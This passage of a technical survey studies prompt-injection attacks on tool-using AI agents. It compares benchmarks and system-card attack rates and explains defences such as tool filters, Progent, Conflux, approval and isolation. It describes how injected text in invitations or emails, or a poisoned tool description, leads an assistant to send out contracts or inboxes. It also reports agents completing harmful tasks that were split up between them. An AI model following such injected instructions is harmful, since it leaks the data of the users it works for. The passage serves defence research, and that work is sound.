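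The researchers chose the 649 attacks because they had succeeded against the single agent, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Some might have failed on a second try without any defence, and some of the other 22,250 might have worked only on the divided system. Cheng and Tsao also did not test attacks designed to survive summarising. Still, a drop from 649 successes to two is too large for these problems to explain easily.

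They describe the division as a hard constraint that holds whatever the model does. This is true of the reader, which has no tool for sending email. But injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the summaries in the full system, and the actor could have followed it. The attacks failed partly because the actor's model did not act on the injected content that reached it, so a more persuasive summary could succeed. *AgentSys* (2026) limits what reaches the main agent by having short-lived agents read the raw tool results and return only data in a form the main agent specified beforehand.

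Dividing a task can also make harm harder to recognise. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handled deliberately harmful requests from users. In a browser test, GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful tasks as a single agent and 5% when an orchestrator passed the work to one other agent. With two specialists that each saw only fragments of the task, the rate rose to 38%. In a coding test, every form of delegation increased the completion rate. The newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding ones under any arrangement. The study did not cover indirect injection, but a similar problem arises in the supplier example, where the email agent never sees the user's request and so cannot recognise that the contract is an odd thing to send.

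### Safer and riskier arrangements

The reading agents in the ServiceNow and OpenClaw tests both had limited permissions. Only the ServiceNow agent could recruit a more powerful one, so the limits on its own tools gave little protection. AppOmni recommends separating agents into teams by task and requiring a person to approve any use of powerful tools.

The form of the sub-agents' reports also matters. Dividing the office assistant's tools among sub-agents leaves its original twelve routes in place if every sub-agent can send free text to an orchestrator that directs all the others. A model then paraphrases the text partway along each route.

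In a safer version of the assistant, the calendar agent would return only the meeting's time and attendee list, and could not call any other agent. The email agent would receive the user's original request along with the orchestrator's instruction, and ordinary code would block attachments that the request did not cover, so the contract would not be sent. But an attacker who had added an address to the invitation's attendee list would still receive the agenda, because the user asked to send it to everyone on that list.

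## What experiments show about tool count and attack success

An orchestrator with many tools gives an attacker more ways in and more harmful actions to trigger than a single-tool pipeline does. It is less clear whether the model itself becomes easier to mislead as its toolset grows. Testing this requires changing only the number of tools, and researchers have published very few experiments that do so. Most attack success rates come from studies that kept the toolset fixed, or changed it along with the tasks, the attack or the model.

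### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Suppose a developer limits the office assistant to two tools, calendar and email, and records how often it follows an instruction in a supplier's invitation to copy the agenda to an outside address. The developer then repeats the test with five added tools that the supplier task does not need, and later with twenty, keeping the model, the user's request and the invitation the same. The assistant always has to read the calendar and can always send email, so the chance that it encounters the injected text ($m$) and the chance that a harmful action is available ($a$) barely change. Any difference in attack success would come from $f$, the chance that the model follows the text.

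The added tools have to be harmless fillers, such as a unit converter. A web reader would give attackers another way to inject instructions and could raise $m$, while a file-sharing tool would give them another way to steal documents and could raise $a$. A developer choosing between two products would want to include both of these effects of a larger toolset, but an experiment that adds every kind of tool at once can't show which kind made the difference.

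Comparing one tool with many is harder, because both systems must also be capable of the same harm. The summariser cannot send email, so an injected instruction to send one will have a 0% success rate however easily the model is misled. Researchers could choose an attack goal that is achievable in both systems, such as putting a false statement in the answer. Or they could start with one tool that both reads and acts, such as the mailbox tool, and add others.

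It is difficult to compare toolsets of different sizes fairly using the same injected text. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a typical attack through a tool's description worked much less well in the later rounds of a long task, while an attack designed for long tasks remained effective. The test of the typical attack used two tools throughout, so it does not show the effect of a larger toolset. But if an attacker wrote the text for a small toolset, reusing it on a large one could make the large one look safer than it is. A careful study would report results both for identical text and for text that attackers had an equal opportunity to adapt to each toolset.

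None of the experiments in earlier sections followed this design. The tests of tool filters came closest, because a filter reduces the number of tools while the model and task stay the same. However, the filter also removes tools that the attacker needs.

Low attack rates make a proper test expensive. The usual approximation for the number of trials needed with each toolset is

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{v_1 + v_2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}, \qquad v_i = p_i - p_i^2$$

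where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two true attack success rates, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ measure how much the outcomes of single trials vary at those rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. If extra tools doubled the rate from 5% to 10%, about 430 independent trials per toolset would be enough, and AgentDojo's 629 cases would cover it. If they doubled it from 0.2% to 0.4%, researchers would need about 11,700. Some current models have single-attempt rates in that lower range, so a test of ordinary size could miss a doubling of the risk.

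### Why InjecAgent and AgentDojo scores do not settle it

Two well-known benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) and AgentDojo, both test multi-tool systems, so they can't show how such systems compare with single-tool pipelines. AgentDojo's tasks can need many tool calls. Each user request in InjecAgent needs only one, but an attack succeeds only if the model goes on to call another tool.

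| | InjecAgent | AgentDojo (first version) |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 1,054 (17 user cases × 62 attacks) | 629 |
| Tools involved | The user's tool, plus one or two that the attacker wants called | 11 to 28 in each suite |
| How the attack text reaches the model | The program supplies a completed first call with the text in its result | The model has to come across it while working |
| What counts as success | The model requests the attacker's tools | The attacker's goal is achieved in the simulated workplace |
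| Completion of the user's task | Not measured | Measured |

Every InjecAgent trial begins with the attack text already in the context, so $m$ is always 1. In AgentDojo, an agent may finish early or take another path and never see the attack text. Weak models may also have looked resistant in AgentDojo because they were incompetent. Incompetence protects them less in InjecAgent, where attacks need only one or two tool calls.

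Attacks succeeded in 24% of InjecAgent cases against GPT-4 and in under 25% of cases against AgentDojo's best-performing agents. Comparing these rates doesn't isolate the effect of tool count, because the models, tasks, attack texts and definitions of success also differed. Wording alone had a large effect. When Zhan and colleagues added a more forceful instruction to the InjecAgent attacks, the success rate against GPT-4 rose to 47% with the same tools.

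### A pilot that limited the tools within reach

A small test from November 2026 comes closer to a controlled comparison. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) mainly studies the cost and speed of connecting models to large tool catalogues, using 12 simulated servers with 42 tools in total. It also includes a security pilot with one open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, and three ways of giving it access to tools.

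In the standard set-up, the model receives every tool's description and calls the tools directly. In "code mode", it receives only two general tools, one that searches the catalogue and one that runs a short program the model writes, which can call any tools the search found. The third set-up adds a selector, a separate model that filters the tools before the main model starts work. The main model then writes programs using only the remaining tools, about 2.4 on average.

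| Set-up | Tools the model sees at the start | Tools it can call | Attack success in 108 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MCP | All | All | 14.8% (16 runs) |
| Code mode | Two general tools | Any that it finds by searching | 9.3% (10 runs) |
| Selector and code mode | About 2.4 | Usually only those | 0% |

Code mode greatly reduced the number of tool descriptions in the context without reducing what the model could do. If long tool lists made models much easier to mislead, attack success should have fallen sharply. It fell from 16 runs to 10, which Rai describes as within noise, so the pilot doesn't show a large effect but can't rule out a moderate one.

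Rai attributes the 0% mostly to the selector making the attacker's target tools unavailable. The selector therefore reduced $a$, and the result provides little evidence about $f$. The model might have tried to follow every injected instruction but had no tool to carry it out. Removing the tools is still useful, because an office assistant that has no file-sharing tool during the supplier task cannot share a file, however persuasive the invitation is.

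The drop from 14.8% to 0% also combines two changes, since the third set-up uses both the selector and code mode. Comparing code mode with and without the selector is cleaner. Attacks succeeded in 0 runs with the selector and 10 without it. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 600 experiments. But the runs came from only six tasks and one random seed, so 108 runs provide much less information than 108 separate tasks would. Similar dependence affected Rai's main experiment, which used 119 tasks built from 21 templates. Two of its six significant results were no longer significant when the analysis accounted for tasks that shared a template.

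Rai calls the security results exploratory and "tiny" and excluded them from the preregistered part of the study. Rai wrote all the attacks, and only one style of attack text succeeded. The servers were simulated, and the model ran with extended reasoning turned off. Even if the runs were independent, zero successes in 108 would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 3%.

Limiting the tools did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. In the main experiment, which had no attacks, the same model completed 85.7% of tasks with standard MCP, 99.2% in code mode and 98.3% with the selector added. By contrast, the AgentDojo filter described earlier lost more than half its utility in the banking suite. Rai's selector left out a needed tool in only three of 119 tasks, although Rai had trained it for this general kind of task.

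Larger catalogues would make the selector's job harder. It chooses from a shortlist produced by an automatic search. Recall, which measures how reliably needed tools made it through, fell to 65% with 200 tools and 44% with 2,000. When the selector leaves out a tool the task needs, Rai's system lets the model search the full catalogue, which makes the attacker's target tools available again. The protection could therefore weaken as the catalogue grows, but Rai reports no injection tests at those sizes.

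The larger catalogues also show why experiments on tool count should measure utility. With 2,000 tools in the standard set-up, the descriptions no longer fitted in the model's context, and the model completed none of ten tasks. An injection test at that size would have produced an attack success rate of zero because the model could not start work.

### Misleading the selector

A selector chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so a malicious description can influence it before the main model receives any input. Rai added one attacker-controlled tool to the catalogue and ran 39 tasks that did not need it. When the tool's description stated that every task required it, a selector built by prompting a general-purpose model chose it in all 39. With either of two milder descriptions, the same selector never chose it.

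Rai also tested a selector that scores each tool separately instead of choosing from a list. When the tool had the insistent description, this selector let it through in 62% of tasks, compared with 69% for the same model before Rai trained it to select tools. With only 39 tasks, that difference could easily be chance.

Selecting a tool only makes it available to the main model, which might still not use it. But the 0% in the pilot depended on the selector leaving dangerous tools out. If the office assistant had a selector, an insistent description could get the poisoned calculator selected for the supplier task, and its instructions about email would be in the context again. Rai concludes that no system should treat a selector's choice as authorisation.

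### Current models by setting

The most recent attack figures come from system cards, in which developers report safety tests of a new model. The cards separate results by setting, such as coding or browsing, which gives some indication of how orchestrators compare with other systems. But Anthropic's cards do not give the number of tools in each scenario, so their figures cannot show the effect of tool count.

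Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Gray Swan kept only attacks that worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 overall. The rate was 0.0% in tool use, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use.

The tool-use scenarios are the closest to the office assistant. Coding agents also usually have several tools, for reading files, editing them and running commands. In computer use, the model views the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. This gives it one broad interface to every program on the machine, like the command shell discussed earlier. Computer use had the highest attack rate, though it arguably involves the fewest tools. The settings also differ in their tasks and attacks, and in whether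 the model reads text or images, so this result doesn't show that having fewer tools is more dangerous.

A different attacker reversed the order. Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and that made 200 attempts at each one. Fable 5.1 was now far more vulnerable in coding than in computer use:

| Test, without filters for injected text | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
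|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Shade in coding, per attempt | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Stronger version of Shade in coding, per attempt | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| Shade in computer use, per attempt | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| Browser attacks, per attempt | 2.64% | 2.09% |

Much of the coding result describes an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1, because Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for cybersecurity misuse and passes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. In the original Shade coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks on it succeeded 9.77% of the time. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The stronger attacker also had no success in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, but succeeded in roughly nine of ten that went to Opus 4.8. A comparison of toolsets could mislead in the same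 way if one toolset triggered the classifier more often, because the two sets of results would then come from different models.

The same model's score can more than double when the benchmark and test setup change, which is enough to hide or be mistaken for a sizeable effect of tool count. In July 2026, Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that attackers had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts on a 28-scenario version of the Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and testing included the switch to older models. Opus 5 then scored 4.8%.

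Differences between developers were larger. In the July comparison, the most resistant model from outside Anthropic was Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models ranged from 20.0% for Sol to 43.9% for Luna. In September, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate outside Anthropic, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra protections. On these scenarios, switching models could change the attack success rate more than tenfold, and nobody has shown an effect of that size from tool count alone.

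### One attempt and many

The rate for a single attempt understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues describe these as coding results, but they appear to come from the tool-use benchmark, which Anthropic reported separately in the model card.

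If each attempt were independent, with the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.047$, this gives $1 - 0.953^{10} \approx 38\%$ for ten attempts, which is a little above the measured rate, and $1 - 0.953^{100} \approx 99\%$ for a hundred, which is far above it.

The formula fails because scenarios are not equally vulnerable. Attempts that succeed tend to fall in the same easy scenarios, where further successes add nothing, while other scenarios survive every attempt. Suppose 63% of scenarios are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and the other 37% never give way. The average for a single attempt is still 4.7%, but the results for repeated attempts are much closer to the measured ones:

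| Attempts | Measured | Equal, independent attempts | 63% vulnerable, 37% immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

A mixture explains the pattern, but it fits closely partly because two of its numbers come from the measurements. Real scenarios probably vary more gradually, and some that survived a hundred attempts might fail on the thousandth. The example still shows why a developer can't predict exposure over time from the single-attempt rate or by simple multiplication. The developer also needs to know how the successes are distributed across tasks.

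Repeated attacks on newer models also succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would give 38% within 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. For Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use, VentureBeat reported 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% within 200, whereas independent attempts would have made success almost certain. The 78.6% would match attacks succeeding in 11 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests had 14 scenarios. In coding, none of 200 attempts on the same model succeeded.

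Attackers can also send one text to many people, as in Anthropic's example of an email that goes to a thousand inboxes. A single Gray Swan attack on Fable 5.1 had a 0.1% chance of working. If the email had the same chance against each assistant, it would succeed once on average. But assistants that run the same model with similar tools are likely to respond to the same email in similar ways, so most such emails would probably fail everywhere and an occasional one would work on many users.

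Extra tools could increase risk by giving an attacker more attempts, even if they did not change how the model responds to each one. An attacker can try different wording through each of the office assistant's reading tools. If those attempts succeeded as often as the ones on Opus 4.5, going from one to ten would make a successful attack about seven times as likely. However, the benchmark repeated its attempts within a single scenario, and the increase could be larger or smaller if the assistant read ten items in ten different tasks.

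## Permission scoping

Permission scoping limits the harm a system can do after its model has followed an injected instruction. In the risk formula, it lowers $a$, the chance that a harmful action is available, and often the average loss $L$. It does not change $f$, the chance that the model follows the instruction. For example, the office assistant does not need to share files with strangers when it emails Thursday's agenda, so ordinary code can withdraw that permission until a task requires it.

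### Least privilege and the reference monitor

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published principles for protecting information in computer systems. One was least privilege, which means a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. Another was fail-safe defaults, which means the system refuses any action unless a rule allows it.

These principles need a component to enforce them, which James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force called a reference monitor. The study required that the monitor check every action, that attackers be unable to alter it, and that it be small enough for people to verify. Narisetty and colleagues apply these requirements to tool-using models. In the office assistant, the monitor would be code between the model and the tools. It compares the tool name and arguments in each request with a set of rules, and the program runs the tool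 only if the rules allow the call. The code does not interpret the text of invitations, so a malicious invitation that manipulates the model cannot override the rules.

Real systems can fall short of each requirement. A built-in tool that bypasses the monitor leaves some actions unchecked. If the rules are in a file the assistant can edit, an injected instruction could cause it to change them. People can verify a few lines of code that compare an address with a list, but not a language model that judges whether an email looks reasonable. Narisetty and colleagues see a similar difficulty when a model writes the rules, even if ordinary code enforces them.

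### Five levels of restriction

A developer can restrict the office assistant at several levels. For the supplier task, the settings might be:

| What the developer restricts | Setting for the supplier task | Attack that could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calendar, documents and email only | Emailing a confidential contract to an outsider |
| Arguments | Email only to the meeting's attendees, with only the agenda attached | Adding an address to the attendee list |
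| Account and data | Read-only access to one folder of documents | Stealing something else in that folder |
| Duration | Access ends once the assistant has sent the agenda | Any attack during the task |
| Approval | The user sees the recipients and attachment first | Hoping that the user approves without reading |

Restricting the tools is the simplest step, and it leaves only two of the assistant's twelve routes from reading tools to acting tools. But the email tool can still send any document to anyone, so the developer also needs rules about tool arguments.

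Those rules are harder to write because the right values may be unknown when the task begins. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The assistant learns the file's identifier only from a search, and the search result might also contain a request to send a copy to an attacker. Both come from untrusted content, but the identifier fills in a detail of the user's task, whereas the request adds a recipient the user never mentioned. The supplier task is harder still because even the legitimate recipients come from an invitation that an outsider wrote.

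The same paper's system, SARA, checks whether a call fits the user's goal, whether it follows from earlier authorised calls, and whether each argument has independent support. When the researchers stopped the argument check from blocking calls, attack success with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.06% to 2.49% on AgentDojo and from 0.17% to 2.73% on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark. Utility without an attack also rose by about three percentage points on each benchmark, so the argument check had been blocking some legitimate calls.

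The service that holds the data, such as the mail server, can enforce restrictions on accounts even if the assistant's own checks have a bug. In the GitHub demonstration, a credential limited to the public repository would have prevented access to the private ones, whatever the model did.

Time limits on permissions are not sufficient on their own. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker can inject an instruction for the model to wait until a later task requires the right tools, so the program also needs to clear the context when it ends the permission.

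### AgentDojo's tool filter

A tool filter, which hides the tools a request does not need, restricts only the first level. In the original AgentDojo version, the model selects the tools before it reads any untrusted content, so an injected instruction cannot influence the choice.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases with the filter. Without it, the same type of attack succeeded in either 48% or 58% of cases, depending on the table in the paper. With the filter, the model completed the user's task without harmful side effects in 56% of attacked cases, up from 50% with no defence. The filter worked well because many user tasks only involved reading, while the attacker's tasks required changing something or sending data out.

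The filter cannot help when the tools needed for the user's task are enough for the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases. If all the successful attacks (7.5% of cases) were in this group, the attack success rate within it was about 44% ($0.075 / 0.17$), close to the lower of the two rates without a defence. This would fit a filter that blocked nearly all other attacks and had no effect on these. The supplier task belongs to this group because it requires email, which the attacker also wants to use.

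The filter also fails when nobody can list the required tools in advance. Suppose the user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests. The model can select the email tool in advance, but whether it will also need the calendar or file-sharing tool depends on the email's contents. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require this kind of planning during the task, while all 60 tasks in its own benchmark do. AgentDyn's tasks also average 7.1 steps and 33 available tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

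*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* tested the filter on both benchmarks with two small models:

| Model and benchmark | Attack success, without → with filter | Utility without an attack, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.8% → 2.0% | 72.5% → 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.1% → 1.8% | 65.0% → 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.3% → 1.6% | 87.7% → 39.5% |
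| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.9% → 1.1% | 79.0% → 24.4% |

The filter blocked most attacks on both benchmarks, but it reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility by 21 percentage points on AgentDyn and six on AgentDojo. Gemini's utility fell by 48 points even on AgentDojo, where the model can usually predict which tools it will need. Unpredictable tasks therefore explain only part of the loss, and a model that chooses tools badly can make the filter impractical. In Rai's pilot, a selector that Rai had trained to choose tools left out a needed one far less often.

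### How Progent writes and checks rules

Progent restricts arguments as well as tools, and can change its rules during a task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a policy as a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. A simplified rule for the supplier task would be:

```
allow send_email when to in ["anna@supplier.example", "ben@supplier.example"]
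```

Conditions can also compare numbers, limit the length of a list or require text to match a pattern. For example, a rule for a payment tool could allow transfers below €100.

When the model requests a tool, Progent finds the rules for that tool and inserts the call's arguments into their conditions. It checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and the first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call. By default, it then returns an error message with the reason and an instruction to continue the user's task another way. A developer can instead have it stop the task or ask the user. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

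People can write permanent rules by hand, such as a company's ban on sending customer records outside. But they can't write a separate policy for every request, so a language model writes the rules for each task:

1. Before the assistant reads any outside content, the model drafts a policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. After each tool call, a model decides whether the call might have produced information that justifies changing the policy. It sees the call but not the result, so injected text in the result cannot influence this decision.
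3. If the answer is yes, a model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
4. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the new policy with the old one.
5. Progent applies the new policy automatically if it allows nothing new. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent accepts a new policy $P'$ without approval only when

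$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The solver searches for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ does not. If there is no such call, the change can only have removed permissions. Shi, He and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, because the set of allowed calls cannot grow unless someone approves the change.

In Progent's main example, the user asks an assistant to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on the messaging service Slack, so the assistant needs new tools, and the solver flags the change for approval. Once the assistant finds the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the rule to that recipient without asking. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this misleads the model that drafts the rules, permission to send email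 would expand the policy, and the reviewer can refuse it.

The guarantee depends on how strict the first policy is. In the supplier task, the model drafts the first policy without the attendees' addresses, so that policy might allow email to anyone until a later update restricts the recipients. An injected instruction could then cause the model to restrict the recipients to the attacker's address. The solver would accept this update because it narrows the old policy, which already allowed that address. A first policy that allowed no email would avoid the problem, but the user would have to approve the recipients once the assistant had read the calendar.

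### Results for Progent

Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, which has ten scenarios and five types of attack. Except when comparing models, they used GPT-4o both to act as the assistant and to write the rules. In most tests, they automatically approved every policy change to simulate a user who never refuses.

| Test | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
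|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all changes approved | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first policy kept throughout | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, with an ideal human reviewer | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 as the assistant | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Agent Security Bench, all changes approved | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The Progent paper reports that the system maintained utility on both benchmarks. The first policy alone provided most of the protection on AgentDojo, which makes sense if most of the benchmark's tasks are predictable from the user's request. On Agent Security Bench, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers' handwritten rules blocked these attacks too.

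Progent also worked in a system with a coordinator and six sub-agents, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. One policy covered the whole system, so a sub-agent could not gain a permission by asking another for help. In the earlier supplier example, a system-wide policy that restricted attachments would have prevented the email agent from sending the contract.

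Two choices in the AgentDojo test favoured Progent. The researchers left out two injection tasks that tried to make the assistant recommend a particular hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop attacks that stay within the task's permissions. They also allowed all non-sensitive reading tools in advance, which made it easier to maintain utility. A developer building an office assistant would have to decide which reading tools are non-sensitive, and might find that few are.

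Other researchers have found larger losses in utility. Progent reduced utility by 30 percentage points in the Tool-Guard tests, and Narisetty and colleagues also saw utility fall when they tested it with a small open-weight model. Li, Wen and colleagues report a sharp drop on AgentDyn, which they attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate rules for larger sets of tools. If they are right, scoping is harder in systems with many tools, which need it most. But AgentDyn's tasks are also longer and less predictable than AgentDojo's, so the number of tools may not be the main cause.

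*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further objections to Progent. The first is that handwritten policies are prone to error, and the guarantee is only as good as the policy. The second is that injected text in a tool result might lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver addresses the second objection when someone reviews the changes it flags, but not when the system approves them all.

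### Conflux and instructions from several parties

Progent assumes one trusted user, but a company's assistant may act on text from many people with different permissions. Progent can partly handle this by applying several permanent policies in order of priority, such as the company's, then the developer's, then the user's. A lower-priority policy can't allow a call that a higher one forbids, but it can allow one that the higher policy doesn't cover, so the company has to explicitly forbid whatever it wants to rule out.

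Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, base permission on who influenced an action. Their system allows an action only if everyone whose information contributed to it has permission to perform it:

$$\mathrm{Permitted}(X) = \{\, a \in A \mid P(u, a) \text{ for every } u \in X \,\}$$

Here $X$ is the set of people who influenced the action, $A$ is the set of possible actions, and $P(u,a)$ means that person $u$ has permission for action $a$. The permissions come from the organisation's existing access controls, so nobody needs to write separate rules for the assistant.

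In one example, Ava asks an assistant to update a customer's record with the status given in Ben's report. Conflux allows the update only if both Ava and Ben have permission to make it. In another, Ava asks for a new calendar event, and the assistant also reads a document from an outsider. The outsider has no permission to create events in the company's calendar, so Conflux blocks the action without needing to determine whether the document contained an injected instruction.

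This is close to David C's rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that a defence needs information from outside the model. Suppose two documents contain the same text, but an authorised colleague wrote one and an attacker wrote the other. A defence that applies a fixed rule to the text and the user's request must treat both documents the same way, so it will either block the colleague or allow the attack.

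Each new contributor can only reduce what the assistant may do, so the order of work matters. An assistant that reads a stranger's document may then be blocked from updating a record. If the update doesn't depend on the document, the assistant can do both by updating the record first. Conflux includes a method for planning the order of reading and acting, but Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have tested it only in simplified models.

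They also compared three versions of the rule on 351 symbolic cases, without using a language model. The task could be completed safely in 208 of these cases, and 48 were vulnerable to an unauthorised action.

| Whose permission the system checks | Safe tasks completed | Vulnerable cases in which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the information | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
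| Everyone known to have contributed | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Most assistants now check only the requester, which gave no protection in the vulnerable cases. The other two versions were equally secure, but uncertainty about authorship blocked 35 safe tasks. This shows that the rule needs accurate records, but not how it would perform in an office. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran AgentDojo only on tasks that involved reading, so they did not measure attack success rate or utility for actions.

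The guarantee fails if the authorship records are wrong. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as its author, the record no longer shows the attacker's influence. Keeping such records accurate is a general problem for defences that label data. The guarantee also covers kinds of action rather than their arguments, and it excludes messages, which Conflux handles through separate checks on visibility and consent, so it would not by itself stop the office assistant from emailing a contract to the wrong person.

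### Human approval

Every design so far leaves some decisions to a person. Approval is useful when code can't determine what the user wants, such as whether the supplier's new colleague should receive the agenda. But it works only if the request shows what will happen. For an email, the user needs to see the full list of recipients, the text, the attachments and the source of any unfamiliar address. A prompt for permission to "use email" gives the user nothing to check. In the calculator attack on Cursor, part of the tool's input was missing from the approval window, so even a careful user could have missed the theft.

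Approving a tool once permits every later call, including calls the assistant makes after reading a hostile email. Approving each call lets the user check its arguments but produces many more requests. An intermediate option is to approve a rule, such as one that lets the assistant email two named people during the current task. Progent uses this kind of approval when a policy has to expand, and users can choose to approve expansions automatically for tools that only read trusted local data.

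An approval also has to apply to the exact action the user saw. Conflux records a fingerprint of each action it authorises and checks it just before the action takes place, so changing the arguments invalidates the decision. The same technique would suit human approvals. Without such a check, a program could show the user one recipient and send the email to another.

Frequent approval requests make careful review difficult. Suppose the assistant makes 40 tool calls a day and one call in 10,000 is malicious. A user who must approve every call would see a malicious one about once every 250 days. Narisetty and colleagues warn of this approval fatigue and add that attackers can target the user's judgement directly. Invariant Labs had already observed that many users choose to allow every call, but neither group measured how often people approve harmful requests.

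Progent reduces the number of approval requests by asking only about policy expansions, which made up 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo. The 0% attack success rate with human review is weak evidence of how real users would perform, because Shi, He and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious address and never allow unrestricted payments. When the system approved every request, the rate on this benchmark was still only 1.0%, because the automatic rules had already blocked nearly all the attacks.

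### What scoping is worth in the two systems

The web-page summariser has few permissions to restrict, because its program fetches only the page the user entered and the model can't request anything else. A developer could stop the program from following a redirect into the company's internal network, and remove images and outside links from the summary so that they can't carry data out. Neither measure prevents a misleading summary, which is the main risk.

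The office assistant gains much more from scoping. In the earlier example with invented figures, attacks on it succeeded 18 times per 10,000 tasks, with an expected loss of €36,000. Suppose scoping reduced the chance that a harmful action is available from 0.9 to 0.17, the share of AgentDojo cases in which the permitted tools were enough for the attack. Successful attacks would fall to 3.4 per 10,000 tasks and the expected loss to €6,800, which is still 68 times the summariser's €100. Rules about tool arguments could reduce the loss further by limiting what each successful attack can take.

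Some tools, such as a command shell, are hard to scope. A tool filter can only keep or remove the whole shell, and rules about its arguments would have to cover almost any command. Replacing the shell with several narrow tools would increase the tool count but make the system easier to restrict. Splitting the mailbox tool into separate tools for reading and sending would likewise let a task that only needs to read email run without the ability to send it.

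## Isolation of tools, contexts and planning

Permission scoping leaves a route open in the supplier task, because the office assistant has to read an outsider's invitation and send an email. Isolation keeps parts of the system apart to limit what can pass from the invitation to the email.

### Three kinds of isolation

A sandbox limits which files and network connections a tool's code can reach while it runs. Separate contexts keep the text one tool returns out of the model call that operates another tool. When planning is separated from reading, one model chooses actions without ever seeing untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but cannot act.

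| Kind of isolation | What it stops in the office assistant | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A malicious calculator reading files on the user's computer | The permitted email tool sending a contract to the wrong person |
| Separate contexts | An invitation's text directly influencing the model call that searches the documents | A misleading report passed from one context to the other |
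| Separate planning and reading | An invitation adding a file-sharing step to the task | A false fact or a wrong address in a planned step |

A sandbox cannot prevent an email tool from sending a message to the wrong recipient, because sending email is the tool's purpose and its code runs the same way whoever the recipient is.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu et al., 2026) divides the subject more finely, with five boundaries between the agent and its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the surrounding environment. It classifies each attack by the boundary where isolation first fails. The supplier's invitation crosses the environment boundary, but the harm happens at execution, so a developer who protects only one of the two relies on that protection never failing.

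### What four existing assistants isolate

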